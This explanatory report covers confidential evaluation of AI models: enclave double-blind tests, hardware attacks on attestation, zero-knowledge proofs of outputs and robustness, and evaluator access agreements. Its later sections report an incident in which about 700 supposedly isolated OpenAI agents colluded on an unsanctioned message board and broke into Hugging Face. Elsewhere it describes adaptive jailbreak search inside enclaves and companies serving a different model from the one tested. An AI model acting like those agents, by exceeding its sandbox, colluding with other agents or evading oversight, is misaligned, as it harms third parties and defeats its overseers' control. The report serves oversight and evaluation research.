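Google announced the first double-blind test of a company's private model in August 2026. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Google had described as the fastest and cheapest of its 2.5 family. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested it with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. OpenMined, another non-profit, supplied PySyft, the software that coordinates the two sides.

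A test of this kind goes through these steps:

1. **Launch.** One side starts the enclave and pays for it, which gives that side the power to switch it off but no other privilege. The Gemini test used a virtual machine on Google's cloud, with Intel's TDX and one NVIDIA H100 GPU with 80 GB of memory.
2. **Attestation.** Each side asks the enclave for a signed report and checks it.
3. **Practice.** If the two sides' code has to fit together closely, each can provide a fake model or fake prompts for the other to practise on. A standard interface makes this unnecessary.
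4. **Upload.** The owner sends the weights and the code that runs the model, and the tester sends the prompts and any scoring code.
5. **Approval.** Each side reviews the other's code, with the hidden sections blacked out. Nothing runs until both have approved.
6. **Run.** The model answers the prompts inside the enclave. In the Gemini test, Google's model server exchanged data with the other software through a channel that exists only within the machine.
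7. **Result.** The enclave sends the results to whichever side the two have chosen in advance.
8. **Shutdown.** The enclave stops and destroys its temporary key, so nobody can read what is left in its memory.

MLCommons had kept the AILuminate prompts in reserve, and no model had ever processed them. They covered subjects such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI encrypted the prompts, and its staff decrypted and graded the answers, so the scoring didn't have to take place in the enclave. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could see neither the prompts nor the answers. According to MINT Research, AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with some small-scale figures. In a second test, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts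 to test for content harmful in Singapore's context.

Nobody has published a safety score from either test. The results are evidence that two organisations can carry out the procedure with secrets they care about, but the public can't learn anything from them about how safe Gemini is.

In an earlier pilot in 2024, staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now UK AISI) ran GPT-2, a public model from 2019, on five rows of a public biology dataset, so there was nothing secret to protect (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*). The enclave was on Microsoft's cloud and combined AMD's SEV-SNP with an H100. The researcher could see the model's whole architecture because the software could not yet hide it. With everyone on one call, writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the data and computing the answers took only 71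 seconds of that, about 4%.

Code review and legal agreements were still the main bottleneck in 2026, according to Trask and colleagues. They also say that the enclave slows computation by less than 5%, but this figure comes from a 2023 blog post by NVIDIA, which makes the hardware, not from a measurement in the Gemini test. In a newer post, NVIDIA reports up to 98% of normal speed on its Blackwell chips, but explains that the slowdown is greater when the GPU receives its work in many small pieces. A test that sends short prompts one at a time might therefore lose more than 5%.

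Model size is a more serious limit. Enclaves can evidently handle models with billions of parameters, which Tlaie and Farrell described as an open question in 2025, but the Gemini test used a small model on one GPU. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte each, take up 1,000 GB and would need 13 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. NVIDIA's newer systems can encrypt the connections between up to eight GPUs. Trask and colleagues plan to try clusters of many machines next.

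### What AVERI still had to trust

The Gemini test didn't fully meet the design's standards. Google's code for running Gemini uses proprietary operations that aren't in any public library, and replacing them would have taken too much engineering work. So AVERI could not inspect all the code, and syft-restrict could not check all of it against the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement.

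The software checks were also incomplete. Google publishes the source code of the enclave's operating system and the expected measurements, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build includes a private signing key, so nobody else can produce an identical file. AVERI could confirm that the enclave was running the version Google had named, but could not compile its own copy to compare. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

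Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this last point increases the trust placed in Google, but they understate the consequence. They argue for enclaves on the grounds that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer are unlikely to collude against the customer. In this test, however, Google was both the cloud company and the model's owner, so AVERI was trying to hide its prompts from the company running the hardware. Google could have cheated by using the uninspected code or signing a false report, probably without help from Intel or NVIDIA.

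The arrangement is still a real improvement on a promise not to keep logs, because Google could have seen the prompts only by deliberately deceiving AVERI, at considerable risk to its own reputation. AVERI was well protected against an accident but less so against fraud. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) says that Google "cannot see" the prompts, but that would be accurate only if AVERI had been able to verify all the code and the report for itself.

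Most of the public evidence also comes from organisations with an interest in the method. *Double Blind Evals* has 30 authors, of whom 23 work for Google or OpenMined and the other seven belong to AVERI, MLCommons and the Singapore institute. According to MINT Research, AVERI's director said that the organisation took no payment for the work, although it does accept free use of models from Google DeepMind and other companies. It would be useful to have an independent security team try to steal the prompts or the weights.

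### Attacks on the hardware

Since 2025, researchers have broken the memory encryption of the main server chips by placing a small device between the processor and its memory. Two early attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, affected Intel servers with older DDR4 memory. In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the firm Synkhronix disclosed TEE.fail, which works on current DDR5 memory. The equipment cost under \$1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). The team extracted secret keys from Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, including SEV-SNP with an extra protection called Ciphertext Hiding.

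The weakness comes from the kind of encryption these chips use. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the same data at the same memory address always encrypts to the same value unless the key changes. Suppose a program keeps storing either "yes" or "no" at one address. Someone watching the memory sees two encrypted values and can tell each time the answer changes. If they learn what one value means, they also know the other. An older Intel design for personal computers changed the encryption with every write and resisted such attacks. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) notes that the way enclaves work changed significantly in the move from PC chips to servers. Fixing the problem would require new hardware.

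The attackers could also steal the keys that sign attestation reports, which may do more damage than reading one machine's memory. With a stolen key, someone can sign a report for an unprotected computer. All four checks would pass, and the tester would send the prompts to a machine that the attacker can read. SecurityWeek reports that stolen keys can also undermine the protection on NVIDIA's GPUs in this way.

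Intel and AMD both replied that their products were never meant to stop physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) keeps such attacks "out of scope", and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation. The usual defence is therefore to keep attackers away from the machine. *TEE Anchor* notes that servers in a well-guarded data centre are harder to attack, since someone has to install the device by hand.

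This works well for the model's owner when the machine is in the owner's building, as in the Gemini test, because a thief would have to get past Google's guards to reach the weights. But Google's staff can reach the machine, so the guards don't protect AVERI's prompts from Google. Trask and colleagues write that a cloud company could not recover the data even by physically inspecting the memory. TEE.fail had shown otherwise ten months earlier, on the same Intel technology, and their paper cites none of this research.

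A neutral data centre would treat the two sides more equally, and the 2024 pilot used one that belonged to neither. The model's owner would then have to trust the data centre's guards with the weights. An owner that refuses to give its weights to a tester may not like this much better, although large AI companies already run their models in other companies' data centres. In a test with a few thousand prompts, the owner seems unlikely to attack the hardware physically, because it would be taking a large legal and commercial risk to see questions it could partly guess. The weights of a leading model are worth far more than the prompts, so attackers would go to greater lengths to get them.

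Some attacks don't need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the root secret behind the attestation keys of EPYC Milan, an AMD server processor. Whoever has that secret can make an insecure machine appear fully updated. This undermines one safeguard in *Double Blind Evals*, the tester's ability to reject chips with old firmware. The Gemini test used Intel processors, so this attack would not have affected it. But a valid attestation report from a broken chip proves very little, so a tester should still ask which processor the enclave uses and look up the known attacks on it.

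### Adaptive attacks inside an enclave

The Gemini test used a fixed list of prompts, which suits a benchmark that must stay secret so it can be reused on the next model. A tester looking for jailbreaks needs to change the attack after seeing the model's answers, and neither pilot's report describes an attempt to do this. The design should allow it in two ways.

The first option is to run the whole attack inside the enclave. The tester uploads an attacker model and a judge model along with the attack program, which the owner approves once. The program can then make thousands of attempts, and the owner never sees them. The attacker in Red-TTT has seven billion parameters, which take up about 14 GB at two bytes each. It might fit on the same GPU as a small target, although training it during the attack needs more memory. An attack that uses gradients could also run there if the owner lets the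 program compute them. But the attacker can't be a commercial model that the tester reaches over the internet, because the prompts would leave the enclave.

A tester who writes attacks by hand needs the second method, in which both sides approve a simple program that accepts encrypted prompts and returns encrypted answers. The tester can then read each answer before writing the next prompt. Without this program, each change to the code needs a new review. At the pace of the 2024 pilot, 20 changes would keep both teams on a call for more than nine hours.

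With an open channel of this kind, the owner can't read the tester's queries, so it can't tell a search for jailbreaks from an attempt to copy the model. It can partly compensate by writing limits into the approved program, such as a maximum number of prompts or a maximum answer length. The tester can't remove these limits later because they are part of the software that both sides have checked.

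Secrecy also hinders repairs, because a model's owner can't fix a weakness it never sees. The enclave is therefore better suited to repeated measurements than to joint work on safeguards of the kind UK AISI did with OpenAI.

The enclave also contains only what the owner puts there. Filters and monitors are often separate programs, and account bans depend on systems that track users over time, so the test may cover the model without these safeguards.

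Trask and colleagues suggest that enclaves could also help to test the cyber skills of very advanced models. They speculate that if a model tried to alter its own weights or escape its restrictions, the hash would no longer match and the machine would stop. The checks they describe would not do this, because the enclave measures each layer of software as it loads, and NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup. A model that changed something in memory after startup would not alter those measurements, so the enclave would need a separate system that keeps checking while the test runs.

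### Why encryption doesn't stop leaks through the answers

An enclave hides data during computation, but the results have to come out in readable form. Tlaie and Farrell call these separate problems input privacy and output privacy, and the enclave solves only the first. An answer from the enclave contains the same information as one from an ordinary interface. A tester who receives all the logits can still work out the model's width, and one who saves the answers can still train another model on them.

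The owner can reduce this leak by returning less. If the scoring takes place inside the enclave and the tester receives only the number of unsafe answers to 1,000 prompts, there are 1,001 possible results. The tester then learns at most about 10 bits of information, and almost nothing about the weights or the model's abilities. If the tester received the answers themselves, at 500 tokens each, the output would be half a million tokens.

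The tester also loses a lot when only a total is returned, because nobody can read the flagged answers to find out how often the judge was wrong. AVERI's staff avoided this problem by reading the answers themselves, which required Google to let the full text leave the enclave. A compromise would be to return the total and a small random sample of answers for people to check.

Repeated runs can also reveal the result for a single prompt, just as repeated averages can reveal a single activation, so the approved program should limit the number of runs as well as the size of each result.

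The timing of a test can also leak information about the model. How long a model takes to answer depends partly on its size and on how the owner has divided it among the GPUs. The report on the 2024 pilot warns that in a large cluster, the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal proprietary details, and leaves the problem for future research. The Gemini test avoided this problem by using only one GPU, but the largest models need more than one. An owner could hide how long each answer takes by holding all the answers back until a fixed time. This wouldn't hinder a benchmark with a fixed list of prompts, but it would slow down an attacker who has to read each answer before writing the next prompt.

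## Can an owner prove a test result without showing the model?

An attestation report from a secure enclave identifies the software that ran, but it doesn't show that the weights belong to the model on sale. Cryptography can show this without special hardware. The owner publishes a fingerprint of the model before the test, then proves that each answer came from the model with that fingerprint. The weights never leave the owner's servers.

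### One test, from commitment to proof

Suppose a company sells a private model that screens job applications, and a tester wants to check it on 1,000 applications. The test has four steps:

1. The owner computes a commitment $c$ from the weights $W$, for example by hashing them, and publishes it. The commitment is binding, which means that the owner can't find different weights that match it. It is also hiding, which means that nobody can work out the weights from it.
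2. The tester sends the applications, $x_1, x_2, \dots$ They have to come after the commitment, because otherwise the owner could train a model to do well on them.
3. The owner runs the model and returns each answer $y_i$ with a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that the owner knows weights $W$ for which $H(W) = c$ and $f(x_i; W) = y_i$, where $H$ computes the commitment and $f$ is the model.
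4. The tester checks the proofs and works out the score.

An honest owner can always produce a proof that passes, while an owner making a false claim has practically no chance of doing so. The tester learns nothing from the proof except that the claim is true.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes the general method of turning the model's calculation into polynomials. The owner records every intermediate number, and each step becomes an equation that these numbers must satisfy. The software combines the equations into a claim that two polynomials are identical. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ can agree at no more than $d$ points, so comparing them at one random point almost always exposes a false claim, if the owner committed to the polynomials before learning the point. If the degree is a million and there are about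 $2^{255}$ possible points, a false claim passes less than once in $10^{70}$ tries. The owner masks the revealed values with random numbers to keep the weights secret.

These equations use whole numbers from a fixed range, so the owner has to round the weights and activations. The proof is therefore about a rounded copy of the model.

The tester in this example still receives 1,000 answers, which someone could use to train a copy. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) suggests adding a proof of the scoring, so that the owner can publish the accuracy and keep the answers private. This takes more computation, and it prevents anyone from looking for problems that the score doesn't show. The paper's example is a face recognition system whose overall accuracy doesn't show that it works much better for white men. In both versions,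 the owner sees the tester's inputs because it has to run the model on them.

### Testing one model and deploying another

South and colleagues describe a "Volkswagen scenario", named after the carmaker that was caught cheating on emissions tests. In it, a company fine-tunes a model for safety, which makes it less capable, and publishes the good safety results. The company then serves customers the version without the fine-tuning.

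If customers can demand proofs for ordinary answers, they can use the commitment to detect when a company serves a different version from the one tested. The company has to prove that the tested weights produce the answer a customer received, and it can't do so if the version it served gave a different answer than the tested weights would.

Proving every answer before sending it would be too slow. South and colleagues propose "predict, then prove", in which the company answers at once, keeps a record and later proves the answer if someone challenges it. This guarantee is slightly weaker because the proof shows that the committed model can give that answer, but not that it did so at the time. The company could have used a model that needs less computation and still pass the check if both models give the same answer.

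Random challenges still make cheating risky. If the company uses a substitute for 10% of queries and the substitute's answers always differ from the tested model's, 30 random challenges have a 96% chance of exposing it ($1 - 0.9^{30}$). If the answers differ only half the time, the customer needs about 60 challenges for roughly the same chance.

Language models complicate this because they choose tokens partly at random. Almost any model could produce almost any text, so the proof also has to fix the random numbers used to choose the tokens. Rounding can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied, so the two sides need to agree on how much difference to allow. The commitment should also cover the system prompt and filters, or the company could change those after the test.

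### Certifying every small change at once

A proof of the model's answers covers only the inputs the tester sent, whereas a robustness certificate covers every input within a chosen distance of one of them, including those no attack has tried.

Suppose a model's margin, its score for the correct label minus its score for the other one, is $2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5$. At the input (0.4, 0.6), the margin is $0.8 - 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.7$. If an attacker can change each input by up to 0.1, the worst choice is to lower $x_1$ and raise $x_2$. This reduces the margin by $2 \times 0.1 + 1 \times 0.1 = 0.3$, so it is still at least 0.4 and no permitted change can alter the label. With changes of up to 0.25, the attacker can reach (0.15, 0.85), where the margin is −0.05 and the label is wrong. In general, the smallest possible margin is

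$$\text{margin} - \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

where $w_i$ is the weight on input $i$ and ε is the largest permitted change.

Anyone who knows the weights can do this calculation. The owner can use a zero-knowledge proof to convince a tester who doesn't know them that the margin stays positive. The tester would know the input (0.4, 0.6), the limit of 0.1, the commitment, and that the model is a weighted sum of two inputs. The proof would hide the numbers 2, −1 and 0.5, the margin of 0.7 and the lower bound of 0.4.

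The owner can prove the claim only for ε below about 0.233 ($0.7/3$). A tester who requested certificates at many values of ε could still find this cut-off, which is the ratio of the margin to the total size of the weights. The owner may therefore want to limit the number of certificates.

### How PANDA proves robustness for a neural network

The calculation is harder for a neural network because the network applies nonlinear functions between layers. A common one is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. CROWN, an established method for certifying networks, bounds each nonlinear function between two straight lines. If a ReLU's input $z$ lies between −1 and 3, its output is at least $z$ and at most $0.75z + 0.75$.

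After replacing the bends with lines, CROWN works backwards from the margin to the inputs. At each neuron it uses the upper or lower line, whichever gives the worse case. The result is a weighted sum of the inputs, which CROWN can bound as in the two-input example. It repeats this process for every layer in turn, because the lines for each neuron depend on the range of numbers entering it.

The bounds are valid but sometimes too loose. Suppose a margin is 0.4 plus the output of one ReLU minus the output of another, and both ReLUs always receive the same input, a number between −1 and 1. The outputs cancel, so the margin is always 0.4. CROWN bounds the two outputs separately and can guarantee only that the margin is at least −0.6. A missing certificate therefore doesn't prove that an adversarial example exists.

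*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, a system for proving that CROWN was run correctly. The owner runs CROWN as usual, commits to the weights and all the intermediate bounds, and proves that each step was correct. This saves work because checking a bounding line is easier than finding one. For a ReLU, the proof shows that the upper line meets the function at both ends of the input range, and that the lower line passes through the origin with a slope of 0 or 1.

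The S-shaped functions sigmoid and tanh need a different check. The gap between the line and the curve is smallest either at an end of the range or where the two are equally steep. They are equally steep at no more than two points, so four comparisons are enough for the whole range. One of these points may lie outside the range, and disclosing that would reveal something about the hidden bounds. PANDA avoids this with a single inequality that CROWN's lines satisfy wherever the point lies.

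The table shows results for classifiers of handwritten digits. Each proof covers one image and uses one processor core. The largest networks have 2.9 million weights.

| Layers and neurons per hidden layer | Function | Time to prove | Time to check | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 20 neurons | ReLU | 23 s | 1.0 s | 3 MB |
| 3 layers, 1,024 neurons | ReLU | 102 s | 4.6 s | 9 MB |
| 4 layers, 1,024 neurons | ReLU | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB |
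| 4 layers, 1,024 neurons | Sigmoid | 327 s | 14.1 s | 31 MB |
| 4 layers, 1,024 neurons | Tanh | 334 s | 14.3 s | 32 MB |

CROWN alone takes 0.44 seconds on the four-layer ReLU network, so the proof takes about 500 times as long. An earlier system, FairProof, checks every combination of active and inactive neurons, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of neurons. On a network with ten hidden neurons, FairProof took 66 seconds to produce a proof and PANDA took 35. But FairProof's proof was much smaller (19 KB against 4 MB) and faster to check. On the smallest digit classifier, FairProof ran out of time or memory on all five images tried.

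The version of PANDA that Zhong and colleagues timed doesn't hide the model. It uses simpler proofs without the zero-knowledge property, and they warn against using this code to protect confidential weights. They expect full secrecy to increase the proving time by a small constant factor, but they didn't measure the increase.

Rounding also weakens the guarantee. PANDA proves that the rounded bounds satisfy its equations, but Zhong and colleagues haven't proved that this implies either the rounded or the original network is robust. In their tests, PANDA's bounds differed from CROWN's by up to about 6% on the digit classifiers. They say a rival system, Azkaban, handles rounding rigorously but is slower and produces larger proofs.

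An owner could also mislead people by choosing which certificates to publish. Zhong and colleagues tried PANDA only on inputs that CROWN had already certified. These were 54 of 100 medical queries for one small text classifier and 3 of 100 texts from a robot-detection test for another. An owner who published only the three successful proofs would make the second model look far more robust than it is. The tester should therefore choose the inputs and report the share that the owner could certify.

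### Proving scores, training and language-model answers

PANDA proves a property of a network, while other systems prove that a particular calculation took place. The table compares three of them.

| System | What the owner proves | Example of measured cost | Security assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | Test answers came from the committed weights | 46 minutes per token for a language model with 250,000 weights | Standard cryptography and a trusted setup |
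| ZKAudit (Waiwitlikhit and colleagues) | The weights came from training on committed data, and the result of an audit is correct | 48 to 328 seconds per image for one training step | A secure hash function and standard cryptography, with or without a trusted setup |
| NanoZK | Each layer of a language model ran correctly with the committed weights | 94 seconds for one small layer | A secure hash function and a problem that quantum computers could solve |

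A trusted setup produces public random numbers that every proof uses. Anyone who kept the secret values behind these numbers could break the system's guarantees. Many people therefore contribute to the setup in turn, and it is secure if at least one of them deletes their part of the secret values.

South and colleagues' system accepts almost any kind of model, but it needs a lot of memory. The file needed to produce proofs for their small language model took up 219 GB. A long answer requires a proof for every token, but the owner already has the text and can produce the proofs in parallel.

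ZKAudit also covers the training data. The owner commits to the data and proves that training on it produced the weights. The tester then names a function of the data and weights, and the owner returns its result with a proof. Checking about 1,000 training images of flowers for copyright violations cost \$108. Estimating whether a recommendation system ranked a film unfairly low cost between \$0.42 and \$10.59, depending on the precision. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point out that the proof doesn't show whether someone tampered with the data before the owner committed to it.

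ZKAudit, PANDA, and South and colleagues' system hide a model's weights but not its architecture. This may matter to owners, since OpenAI asked Carlini's team not to publish even the widths of its GPT-3.5 models. Zhong and colleagues suggest adding dummy layers and weights to hide a network's exact size, though this would presumably make the proof slower.

*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) divides a language model's calculation into layers. The owner commits to the numbers that pass from each layer to the next and proves each layer separately. Each layer's output commitment must match the next layer's input commitment, so the owner can't swap a layer without causing a mismatch. A tester can save time by checking only some of the layers, but won't notice changes in the others. The owner must therefore commit to all the layers before learning which ones the tester will check.

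Wang measured complete layers only up to a width of 128, so the figure of 68 seconds on a GPU for one layer of the smallest GPT-2, which has a width of 768, is a projection. At that rate, the model's 12 layers would take about 14 minutes one after another.

Faster systems now handle much larger models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for zkLLM, an earlier system, on Llama-2-7B. *Sable* (2026) reports proving times of 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds per weight and token for a model with 32 billion weights. At this rate, proving 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each would take roughly two to three hours on one GPU, which is practical for a serious evaluation. Sable doesn't yet hide the weights, but its paper reports a similar 0.56 picoseconds per active weight and token for FlashProve, which does hide them.

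Computation is therefore much less of an obstacle than it was in 2024, though leading models may be far larger than these. The owner must also compute a commitment once for each version of a model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a paper on proofs of training, reports that this takes 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights. At that rate, committing to a model with a trillion weights would take about a day and a half.

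Some systems are faster because they check or hide less. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only a sample of the layers and has done so for a model with 70 billion weights, though only in a single run. *Towards Verifiable AI* describes a method that commits to a whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals a small part of it for checking. Each of this method's proofs includes some of the model's weights, so a tester could collect more of the weights by asking for more proofs.

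### Computing on encrypted or secret-shared data

Zero-knowledge proofs hide the model from the tester, but the owner still reads the prompts. Homomorphic encryption can hide the prompts as well. The tester encrypts the prompt, the owner runs the model on it without decrypting it, and only the tester can decrypt the answer.

With multi-party computation, the two sides split each secret number into random-looking shares and hold one each. For example, a weight of 7 could become 19 and −12. To add two secret numbers, each side adds its own shares. To multiply them, the sides have to exchange messages, and a large language model performs billions of multiplications for every token.

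Neither technique by itself gives an outsider evidence that the owner used the advertised model. SecureCROWN, for example, lets a tester obtain a robustness certificate without revealing the input or ε to the owner. But according to Zhong and colleagues, it assumes the owner follows the protocol, and outsiders can't check the result.

Protecting against a cheating participant is expensive. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues cite a rough estimate that training an eight-layer image classifier with this protection could require up to 5 petabytes of communication, at a cost of \$450,000 in cloud fees. This estimate can't be converted into a price per answer for a current language model, and reliable figures for that price are hard to find. An enclave looks more practical for a test that must hide both the weights and the prompts.

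### Why a proof can't replace an adversarial tester

A proof covers a question that the two sides fixed in advance, but an adaptive tester chooses each new prompt after reading the last answer. Waiting minutes for a proof after every attempt would slow the search badly. The tester can instead attack through the ordinary interface and later demand proofs for a random sample of the answers. This would expose an owner who gave the tester a more cautious model than customers get. If every attempt fails, though, the proofs only confirm which model the tester attacked.

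The two sides could also fix an attack program in advance and let it choose the inputs. ZKAudit can prove the gradient calculations used in training, so in principle an owner could run a white-box attack and prove that it did so honestly. If each attack step took as long to prove as one of ZKAudit's training steps, proving a 20-step attack on one image would take between 16 minutes and almost two hours. The owner would also have to see the tester's program.

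A proof is also only as informative as the test behind it. South and colleagues warn that a poor model trained to do well on a known benchmark would pass every check, and committing to the model first prevents this only if the owner has not already seen the questions.

A sound robustness certificate covers adaptive attackers, because it proves that no adversarial example exists within the range it covers. But that range includes only small numerical changes, which suit images much better than language. A jailbreak may translate a request, hide it in a story or spread it over several messages. Even swapping a word for a synonym can greatly change the numbers that represent it, so a correct certificate for a text classifier may not cover the paraphrases an attacker would try.

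With a language model, the two sides would also need a precise definition of a harmful answer. They could use a judge model and prove that it had scored an answer as safe, but the proof would still be valid if the judge were wrong.

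## What do contracts and on-site access protect, and what do they cost the test?

Interfaces, enclaves and proofs limit what a tester can see. An owner can instead show the tester source code, training data and internal records, and use contracts and supervision to control what information leaves the site. To find out whether a model misbehaved during training, or whether the company's monitors would have detected it, a tester needs internal records that no public interface returns.

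### The leak that each rule addresses

The table lists the main safeguards. An agreement can combine several of them.

| Safeguard | How it works | Leak it addresses | What it can cost the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement | The tester promises not to reveal or reuse the owner's secrets | A tester who publishes secrets or passes them on | The tester may be unable to show the evidence for a finding |
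| Least-privilege account | The account opens only the files and tools that the agreed test needs | Secrets unrelated to the test | The tester can't follow an unexpected lead |
| Clean room | The tester works in a closed room, on the owner's machines, and takes out only approved notes | Copied files | The tester may have to work without their own tools |
| Clean team | A separate group sees the secrets and gives its colleagues only the conclusions | Know-how that spreads through the tester's organisation | Colleagues can't check the evidence |
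| Supervised visit | An employee accompanies the tester | Photographs, and access beyond what the owner agreed to | Staff may speak less freely |
| Limit on working for rivals | The tester may not work for a competitor at the same time | Secrets carried in someone's memory | Fewer qualified testers are available |
| Review before publication | The owner reads the report first and may remove parts of it | Secrets in the report itself | The owner can weaken the findings |

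The physical rules work best for weights. Nobody can memorise billions of numbers, so a tester can't take the model without taking a file. But a useful training method may fit in a sentence, which a tester can remember after leaving. To protect such secrets, the owner has to rely on the confidentiality agreement and on limits to the tester's other work. A court can award damages if the tester breaks the agreement, but by then a competitor may already be using the method.

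OpenAI combined several of these rules in a pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring system, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

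The testers found several new vulnerabilities, so the supervision evidently didn't prevent a useful test. Outside readers were more limited in what they could learn, because OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, though they said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

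### Six days inside OpenAI

The same two organisations also investigated a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

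OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the hacking test itself had contributed. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards had worked and how OpenAI was handling the incident.

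OpenAI also set the dates. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* describes the scope as the single week of the attack. It formally began on 26 June, but almost all the transcripts the investigators reviewed were from 7 July or later.

The investigators couldn't query the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had closed that model to its own researchers too. The investigators also had to request data from OpenAI because they couldn't retrieve it from the company's systems themselves. METR had recently called for broader access that would let outside experts run the models involved in an incident and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

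The original plan was for two days on site at the end of July. In their first draft, the investigators questioned how OpenAI had put the data together, and OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August. During these two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. In their second draft, they noted that the set was incomplete. For a third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. Together, the two overlapping sets contained about 1,300 transcripts.

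A set chosen for signs of a break-in could misrepresent the whole group, since it might leave out agents that used the board for something else. The larger set also helped the investigators discover on the last visit that "PHASEONE" was an agent's name. They had thought it was a stage in one of the agents' joint projects.

Investigators who can't search the owner's systems can still check whether they have received everything. Wijk and colleagues picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. They concluded that the agents whose transcripts they had were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although many transcripts lacked small pieces. (An investigator who traced all 100 messages could be 95% confident that missing agents wrote at most about 3% of the messages.) But OpenAI supplied both the messages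 and the transcripts, so the check could not reveal an agent that was missing from both.

The investigators also could not read all the evidence in six days. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents under investigation, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. The investigators checked what they could by hand but expect some errors remain.

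### What redaction changed

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the broad scope and terms of their work. It could redact any other non-public information. Wijk and colleagues mark several effects:

- OpenAI allowed only thirty passages of raw chain of thought, to protect its intellectual property. The private report had more than a hundred, so the public one paraphrases some of them, in curly brackets.
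- Some quantities are missing, including details of the agents' budgets and of the number launched. The public report says only that there were at least tens of thousands.
- Part of one leading agent's name appears as "[big]".
- OpenAI removed some context on how the main model was trained and used.

The investigators state on the first page that, apart from the redactions they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. This is plausible for the seven questions, since an agent's exact budget hardly affects the finding that it coordinated other agents. The training details would matter more for explaining why the model behaved this way, but the agreed scope had already excluded that question. A statement about redactions covers only what the investigators found and then had to leave out, so readers also need to know what the owner never let them investigate.

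OpenAI also commented on the draft, and in response the investigators made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They stand by their findings. Readers can't tell where a harsher sentence was replaced with a milder one, though they can see where a number is missing.

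### Anthropic's agreement with Faculty

After the incident, both companies promised embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside a company for an extended period. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that these outsiders should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access".

On 18 September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as a partner. Faculty will attack models, test safeguards and assess alignment, meaning whether models behave as people intend. Anthropic says embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, so they can watch models during training, follow the company's decisions and talk to staff. They could check whether Anthropic keeps its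 safety commitments, which a tester can't learn from a model's answers.

The announcement of Anthropic's partnership with Accenture didn't settle who may see or redact which information. Anthropic acknowledges there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Accenture will also work with other AI developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

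The financial ties between Anthropic and Accenture are a further complication. Each company expects to invest at least \$1 billion over five years. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly, although it thinks pooled or government funds should pay for it in the long term. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* points out that Accenture also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to companies under a separate business relationship.

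### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI models. The table is based on the announcements as quoted in the newsletter thezvi and in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. For METR, the last column gives the general rule that OpenAI described to reporters.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see | What it can publish |
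|---|---|---|---|
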